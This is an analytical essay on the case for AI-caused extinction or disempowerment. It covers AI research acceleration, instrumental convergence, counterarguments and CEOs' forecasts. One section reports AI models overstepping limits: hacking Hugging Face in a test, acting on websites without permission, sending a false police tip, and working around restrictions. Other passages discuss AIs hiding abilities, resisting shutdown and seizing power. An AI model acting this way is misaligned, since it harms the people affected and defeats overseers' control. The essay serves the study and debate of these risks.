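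Anthropic published a different measure the same month, rating its AI research and development work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At that level the model "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and did not reach level 5 in any of it.

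The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a share of the work can't be converted into a speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervisors need time to check its work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic admits that no standard method exists for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

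Counts of code have a similar weakness. Thomas Kwa of the testing organization METR argues that a large rise in Anthropic's code output implies a much smaller rise in the speed of its research, because people use more code for each idea when code is easier to produce. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### Choosing experiments

If computing power is the bottleneck, a researcher who learns more from each experiment can speed up research as much as extra chips would. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. The same second model wrote and ran the code in every trial, to keep programming skill out of the comparison.

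Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI advice. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on a single chip. If a model took 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its multiplier would be 2.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Project's model, and the probability that choosing experiments better could by itself sustain runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%.

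A second measure from the same trials, the quality of the final result regardless of the time taken, gives less reason to expect an explosion. That score doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models now reach the expert's level much sooner than they used to, but the amount by which they surpass it is growing at the same rate as before.

The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts also did not attempt the harder version, so a like-for-like comparison may be more favorable to the model.

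None of the 540 final solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. Most models adjusted known recipes or combined them. The human solutions contained no inventions either, so the result does not clearly support the skeptics' view that AI can carry out research but not originate it. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

### Choosing problems

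A researcher also has to choose which problems to work on, and models do worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude had written the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear, high-confidence difference in score.

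The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimated the figure for people at 77% by comparing the preferences with scores from other researchers who had judged the same proposals. A more common method gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

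TasteVal checked choices against the results of experiments. TASTE used expert opinion instead, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model that disagreed with the experts may have had worse judgment, or it may have been right about something they missed. The experts disagreed with each other even over pairs selected for being clear, which suggests that their opinion is an uncertain guide to which research would succeed.

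If models can run research projects but can't choose them, people will still have to choose, and it is unclear how much this would slow the work. A well-chosen problem can occupy a team for a year, but a research director with thousands of fast agents would need new problems every day, and might start choosing them badly or let the agents choose.

### Twice the old pace

The most direct evidence came on November 5, 2026, from the nonprofit METR, which had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

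Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. On these figures, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

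Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had already found such surveys to be poor evidence in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, partly because few people answered and partly because people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company might progress only twice as fast if its researchers spend much of the time they save waiting for chips or decisions.

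Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Most of METR's comparison period falls after that, so the earlier change can't easily explain the newer speed-up, but another improvement in training methods could explain part of it.

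The explosion argument predicts a doubling of the pace of progress in the early stages, but a very good tool that helps once and then reaches its limit would have the same effect. The difference is whether the better models then speed up progress again. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next five years will bring ten years' worth of progress, compared with 62 years' worth if it starts there and doubles every year.

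METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a road map, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

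## Whether a more intelligent AI would kill or disempower people

Suppose AI research simply continues at the pace METR measured at Anthropic, without any explosion. It could still produce machines that outperform people at most mental work. The fourth premise is that such machines could and would take control or kill, and it combines five claims:

1. The AI pursues goals of its own.
2. Those goals differ from ours.
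3. Power helps with almost any goal.
4. The AI can gain that power.
5. People cannot stop it.

The claim about power comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Nick Bostrom added the argument that an AI's goals could be almost anything, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made both ideas famous. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combined all five claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concludes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

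### Whether an AI would have goals of its own

In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. By that definition, even a chess program has a goal. He said it made no difference whether engineers used neural networks or some other design.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, gives two reasons to expect advanced AI to pursue goals. Companies want AI that pursues goals because it can do more of a customer's work. MIRI also thinks that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. For example, an AI that has to get a drug approved over five years can't follow a fixed script, because when a trial fails, it has to notice and find another way to get approval.

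Omohundro expected such systems to become more consistent over time. Suppose one prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers, it can spend $30 and end up where it started. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro thought an AI that could modify itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them.

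In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) doubts that this pressure is strong, because an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the doomsday argument. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, points out that no physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximizing requires. She describes a scale that runs from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years and would never look for a strange new way to do it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen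 ways, and Grace thinks people buying AI may feel the same.

In one of the safe futures Grace sketched in 2022, most customers bought systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do. That scenario has aged, because companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours. But most of these agents work toward something their user asked for and then stop, while the doomsday argument depends on an AI that keeps pursuing something its makers didn't intend.

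### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could in principle care only about the digits of pi, or the number of grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

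Bostrom disputes the common intuition that a truly intelligent machine would realize that counting sand is pointless. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would schedule his dentist appointment for a Tuesday and refuse the anesthetic. He may be irrational, but he could still plan his week brilliantly. Bostrom argues that an AI could likewise be superb at planning and indifferent to moral truths, if there are any.

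This argument concerns only what is possible, so it removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind but doesn't show that any actual AI will have bad goals. Bostrom accepts that designers might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, though he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that values only calculating the digits of pi.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is likely to have bad goals because engineers grow it instead of crafting it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares a model's weights to DNA. A biologist can read every letter of someone's DNA and still not be able to predict how that person will behave, and engineers understand weights even less well. Training rewards good behavior, but many different goals could produce that behavior during training.

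On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food as an example. Sweet and fatty foods were good for our ancestors, so their taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily. People later invented Oreos and Doritos, which satisfy the same taste but are unhealthy. An AI whose training rewarded helpfulness might likewise end up pursuing something that usually accompanied helpfulness, such as users' expressions of approval. With more power, it might find a way to get approval without helping anybody.

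The two writers also think that a good future is too specific to happen by luck. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction would still be absurd unless something powerful was steering the world toward it.

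Grace replies that AI learns well from examples. Faces are fragile in the sense that a drawing without a nose doesn't look human, but programs trained on many photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. She thinks Yudkowsky's older examples of disastrous goals, such as one that omits boredom and so fills the future with a single repeated moment, are mistakes a person might make when writing down human values from memory. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might rule no worse than a stranger would.

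The whale comparison has a similar weakness. AI companies are trying to bring about the good outcome, so a better comparison is a world where several rich companies are breeding purple whales.

But a system could learn what people value without pursuing it, just as a con artist learns what a victim cares about. Grace concedes that training might produce a system that understands its situation and fakes the goals its trainers are looking for, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Nobody knows how often this would happen with systems much more capable than today's. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, was describing the same gap in knowledge when he said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

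Some critics say the worry projects human psychology onto machines. In a 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun makes a similar objection. This is a good objection to films in which robots come to resent their masters, but Omohundro's argument doesn't assume any urge to dominate.

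### Why power would help with almost any goal

Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. It can't win games if someone switches it off, and it would find better moves with more computers. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, it will therefore resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called these tendencies "drives" and said that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

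Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to want some of the same things as means to those goals, including survival, better technology and more resources. They also have reason to stop anyone from changing their goals, since an agent that no longer wants something is unlikely to bring it about. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, he notes, but most file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals.

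His best-known illustration is an AI told to make paperclips. After using up its wire, it turns every atom within reach, including those in people, into more paperclips. Giving the AI a modest target doesn't obviously help. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with its other goals.

Grace objects that gaining power takes a lot of effort and resources. She gives her own wish for good romance as an example. Taking over the universe would probably help her find it, but would never be the best way to do so.

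An AI with the same goal might cooperate or try to take over, depending on its chance of success. Suppose it scores 100 by doing its job, 1,000 by taking over the world, and 0 if it tries to take over and fails. At a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth 10 on average, so the AI does its job. At 20%, an attempt is worth 200, so the AI makes one. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an AI that cooperates because cooperation yields the most digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". If AIs have goals of this kind, the good behavior of weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones would behave.

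Many goals would give an AI little reason to seize power. An AI that has to finish a report by Friday would gain almost nothing from ruling the world. Suppose an outcome without a takeover attempt is worth 100 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If a successful takeover is worth 1,000, an attempt makes sense at a 10% chance of success, but if it is worth 101, the AI needs a 99% chance. Grace gives the example of a chess player who cares only about the timed game in progress and so has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for later games. She also notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so companies may have little reason to train AI with extremely long-term goals.

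Retellings of Bostrom's argument tend to leave out his qualifications. His claim about unlimited resources concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. He accepts that expansion may not be worth the effort for one that faces equals or lacks easy ways to use resources. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or continued operation could be useful to an AI for some other purpose, but that it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. The danger comes from a system with long-term, hard-to-satisfy goals and a realistic chance of winning.

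### Whether intelligence turns into power

Max Tegmark gives the usual argument that a more intelligent AI could disempower people in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). "Intelligence gives power," he says, and points out that people keep tigers in cages at the zoo.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, thinks the story of an AI covering the planet with paperclip factories confuses intelligence with power. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he writes that the factories would need planning permission, opponents would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. Data centers already meet this sort of resistance.

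Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thinks the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is the claim that a more intelligent AI would kill or disempower people. They often compare a conflict with AI to chess, where players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI, he argues, would start with almost nothing against governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power from it. Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because they controlled the money, the factories and the armies.

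Lee also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a trained neural network is too complex for its makers to predict, yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. If complexity prevents people from predicting what a network will do, the complexity of DNA should at least slow a superintelligence down.

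Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what millions of people worked out and passed on. Grace argues that individual talent makes less difference. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So she sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

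Tegmark's tiger example supports her point. A person alone with a tiger and no tools would lose. Tigers are in cages because generations of people learned to make steel, nets and tranquilizer darts.

Grace's objection counts for less if there are many AIs. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI with human-level ability could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating and at using what humanity has written down. If power comes from numbers and pooled knowledge, as she says, a population of AIs could have a lot of power.

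How much power AIs had would depend on how much of the world's mental work they did and how much of that work served their own ends. Grace thinks AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over and AIs equal to a million human civilizations probably could, which leaves a very wide range in between.

AI systems also lack things that make people powerful. They can't vote or own property, and what they earn goes to their owners. Grace expects this to limit them. But owners have good reasons to give AI some of these powers, because an agent that can spend money, sign in to accounts and make decisions is more useful than one that has to ask each time.

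Grace's most general objection is that the doomsday argument would also apply to corporations. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, seeks power, and pursues goals that differ somewhat from everyone else's. Corporations cause serious harm, but few people expect them to end humanity. The obvious reply is that they consist of people, who can refuse orders and leak documents, and who need somewhere to live. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference, but says it then has to be part of the argument. If human employees are what keeps corporations from being that dangerous, replacing them with AI would gradually remove the safeguard.

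### Engineered disease, robot industry and manipulation

After Coxon resigned, reporters asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people. A CNN article, reprinted by Scripps News as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, describes several possible routes, including an engineered disease and an industry of robots and factories that can build more of themselves until AI no longer needs people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that an AI without a body could trick people into doing physical work for it. Soares said that if AIs want more computers and don't care about people, they may change the world until people can't survive in it.

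Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that biology is much less forgiving than this suggests. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece out of place makes the whole thing collapse. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. Knowledge is not the main obstacle either. Information about chemical weapons has long been public, but they remain rare because governments control the materials and enforce the law.

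Xing's objection is strong against today's systems, and against any scenario in which a clever design leads directly to catastrophe. It would be weaker if machines ran most laboratories and factories, because fewer people would be able to notice a problem. That future may be distant. CNN notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his deadlines for selling humanoid robots, and no factory yet builds copies of itself.

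Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the doomsday claims can't be tested. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, which means that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Soares thinks the details of the catastrophe are beside the point, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. Xing calls this "handwaving".

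We can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about. A beginner playing the world chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing a single move in advance. But the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of champions beating beginners, and there is no such record of superintelligences fighting humanity.

Khlaaf's objection applies to some parts of the argument more than others. Researchers can test whether training gives models unintended goals, whether models resist being shut down, and whether they hide what they can do, but they can't safely test whether a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. Jensen Huang's estimate of 0% is no easier to check in advance, at least for a few years.

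Extinction is also much harder to bring about than disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so some might survive and adapt after an unprecedented catastrophe. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a catastrophe. Governments and companies could hand over one decision after another because the AI made each one better, until nobody knew how to take them back. Xing's points about materials and laboratories don't apply to this kind of handover, so the case for disempowerment is stronger than the case for extinction.

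### Whether people could stop it

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI takeover and turn the computers off, and Shermer quotes him approvingly. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* answers that a superintelligence would hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it was ready to win. Being indispensable might be enough, because a government that knew its AI was untrustworthy would still hesitate to switch it off if the hospitals and the power grid depended on it.

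Lee has a better answer than the off switch, which is that people could ask the second-best AI for help against the best. He expects rival companies to be only a few months apart. Similarly, someone who is losing to a chess program can run another copy of it, play the moves it recommends, and have roughly even chances.

How well other AIs could help people guard against the most capable one depends on the speed of progress. A company with a three-month lead has a model about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The AIs that help would also have to be trustworthy. If current training methods tend to produce the wrong goals, the second-best AI, which another company trained in much the same way, may have the wrong goals too.

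Competition could also discourage people from stopping a dangerous system while they still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China: one side could lose, the race could start a war, or both sides could neglect safety and lose control of AI. Coxon described the same pressure among companies. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so such a race isn't inevitable.

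### What models did between July and October 2026

In the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. CNN reported that in September the company disclosed further cases of misalignment, including one in which an unreleased model generated an instruction to itself to disregard its normal constraints. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites without permission, including some belonging to US government agencies.

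These incidents show that current control of AI is imperfect, since both companies had strong reasons to prevent them and didn't. According to Fortune, one of the Claude models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. That delay seems to weaken Schmidt's assumption that people would notice.

In most of the cases Anthropic described, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that an intelligent system would treat a barrier to its goal as one more problem to solve.

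But nothing in the reports suggests that a model was trying to take over, or could have done so. LeCun said the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were doing what people had asked them to do, which fits the published account. An AI that cuts corners on an assigned task is very different from one that pursues power for years for its own ends. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarizes an analysis by MIT Technology Review, also describes today's systems as far from being able to cause human extinction.

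### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to the doomsday view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Where mistakes can kill people, adoption is even slower, and for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer had reported good accuracy,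 but when researchers checked the program in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to an AI's goals. Engineers have long controlled systems they don't fully trust by restricting access, monitoring what happens, requiring approval for risky steps and installing circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI in these ways. They argue that an AI that took instructions as literally as the hypothetical paperclip machine would fail at small tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory, and its makers would have to fix it or lose their customers.

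The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for hospitals and banks, but AI companies adopt their own products much faster. Within a few months, OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its researchers, and the company didn't have to rebuild any facilities. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't protect against what a model does before its release, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

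However, an AI trying to take control of the world would have to leave the lab and deal with the slow, regulated institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their essay is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden takeover than against an escape. Their reply to the paperclip story also doesn't address an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well, because customers would see no failure to make them reject it before then.

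### The long chain of ifs

Shermer's main objection is that doomsday would happen only if every event in a long series happened. He quotes Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, who lists five conditions, from "if we succeed in building human equivalent AI" to "if we fail to pull the plug", and calls the risk improbable though not impossible.

The arithmetic seems to support him. The five claims in this premise, plus the assumption that somebody builds a superintelligence, make six steps. If each has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 50% each, it is 1.6%.

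Yudkowsky thinks this way of reasoning is a trap. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he recalls that in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put the chance at 2%. Trump won. His win alone proves little, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the stages weren't independent. A candidate who has survived the first three is evidently stronger than Silver thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should go up.

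The same could be true of AI. Suppose nobody knows whether very capable systems are hard or easy to control, and the odds are even. Each of the six steps has a 90% chance if they are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all six is now half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%.

| Chance of each step, taken alone | All six, if independent | All six, if they share a cause |
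|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 41% (steps at 95% or 65%) |
| 50% | 1.6% | 27% (steps at 90% or 10%) |

The numbers in the last column are only illustrations, and a weaker common cause would have a smaller effect. Some connection is still likely, because a more capable AI has a better chance both of gaining power and of keeping people from stopping it.

Winfield's chain also describes only one route, in which a machine improves itself and starts consuming resources. Sienicki and Sienicki add harmful use by people, failures within organizations, and competition that pushes companies to release unsafe systems. These routes need different chains, some of which don't involve an AI with goals of its own. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Here a common cause has the opposite effect, lowering the total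 toward 10% if it makes the routes tend to succeed or fail together.

The number of steps in an argument is partly a matter of taste. Six steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of 26%. If each step is split in two, the halves should have a chance of about 89% each, which keeps the total at 26%. A writer who gives each half 80% instead lowers the total to 7% without adding any evidence.

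Multiplying probabilities can also make a good outcome look unlikely. For things to go well, someone might have to find a reliable way to give AI the right goals, every leading company would have to use it, nobody could steal a model that lacked it, and so on. If there are six such conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of a good outcome is 26%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason somewhat like this when they compare a good future to eight purple whales. Lee would object that not all the conditions are necessary, because people with good AI could cope with someone else's bad AI.

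Shermer's remaining arguments have held up less well. He wrote in 2017 that AI was developing more slowly than predicted, so there was plenty of time to add safeguards. He also noted that no prediction of the apocalypse has ever come true, but this is weak evidence because nobody would have survived to record one that had.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step shows how confident someone has to be in each one. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. For six steps to produce that figure, each would need a probability of more than 98%, given the ones before it. Grace's objections make that hard to defend at almost any step. She doesn't see how anyone could find doom overwhelmingly likely, though she calls the risk a reasonable concern. Six steps at 70% each, which leaves a good deal of room for her objections, give a 12% chance of extinction.

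## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

The fifth premise is that all this will happen soon. The people most often quoted on the timing run the companies involved: Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The first four see their companies' models before the public does, and all five have a great deal of money at stake.

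### What each has predicted

The five don't all predict the same thing. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a person can, and works on its own for days or weeks. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive ability people have. Musk compares AI with the most intelligent person alive.

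| Who | Said | Claim | Definition | Date forecast | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | None | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Musk | April 2024 | AGI, "probably next year" | Smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI may be smarter than any human | None | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
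| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible | None | "A few thousand days" | Open |
| Altman | June 2025 | AI will probably "figure out novel insights" | None | 2026 | Came true |
| Altman | October 2025 | An "intern-level" research assistant is plausible | Does well-defined tasks under human direction (as OpenAI put it in 2026) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| Altman | February 2026 | "Early versions of true superintelligence" may exist | Eventually better than any executive or scientist at their jobs | About 2028 | Open |
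| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI could arrive | As above | "As early as 2026" | Not yet |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | Whose code, not specified | June to September 2025 | Late or missed on most readings |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Powerful AI | As above | Even odds by 2027–2029, 90% by 2036 | Open |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI | All human cognitive abilities | 2030 | Open |
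| Huang | March 2024 | AGI | Does well on every test people can list | 2029 | Open |
| Huang | March 2026 | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Can build a billion-dollar company | Already here | Disputed |

More recent statements have mostly avoided dates for human-level AI. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he had given a timeframe for a more specific danger, worrying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Altman and Huang replied that AI companies would pace themselves safely, as Bloomberg's Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

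### Amodei and 90% of the code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), recorded on March 10, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code, but Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone writes.

The six months ended on September 10. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* reported this as confirmation. But when Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

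Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes that exchange and concludes that the forecast failed. It estimates, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI was writing about half of the lines engineers merged into the company's shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are counted.

Later figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI measured different things. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The same month Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming for Anthropic's products at 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. According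 to a footnote, the higher estimates from the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure is conservative because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

The figure of over 90% comes from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and covers "contributions" to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or explain how much of the code went into use without human changes. Still, investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the figure is better evidence than a remark on stage.

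The verdict on the forecast depends on which code counts.

| Code that counts | AI's share around the deadline | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Unknown, but about 50% even at Google | Not yet, as far as anyone can tell |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps on time |
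| Code from some Anthropic teams | About 90% | On time |

Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that the share of Google's code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20 to 30% for some of the company's projects. Thubron warns that some companies count new code and others count code that reaches customers.

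Amodei was wrong on the first reading, which is how the press understood him, and on the second his forecast came true eight to twelve months late. But it would have been a much larger mistake to hear him in March 2025 and expect little to change, when Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had only just risen above the low single digits.

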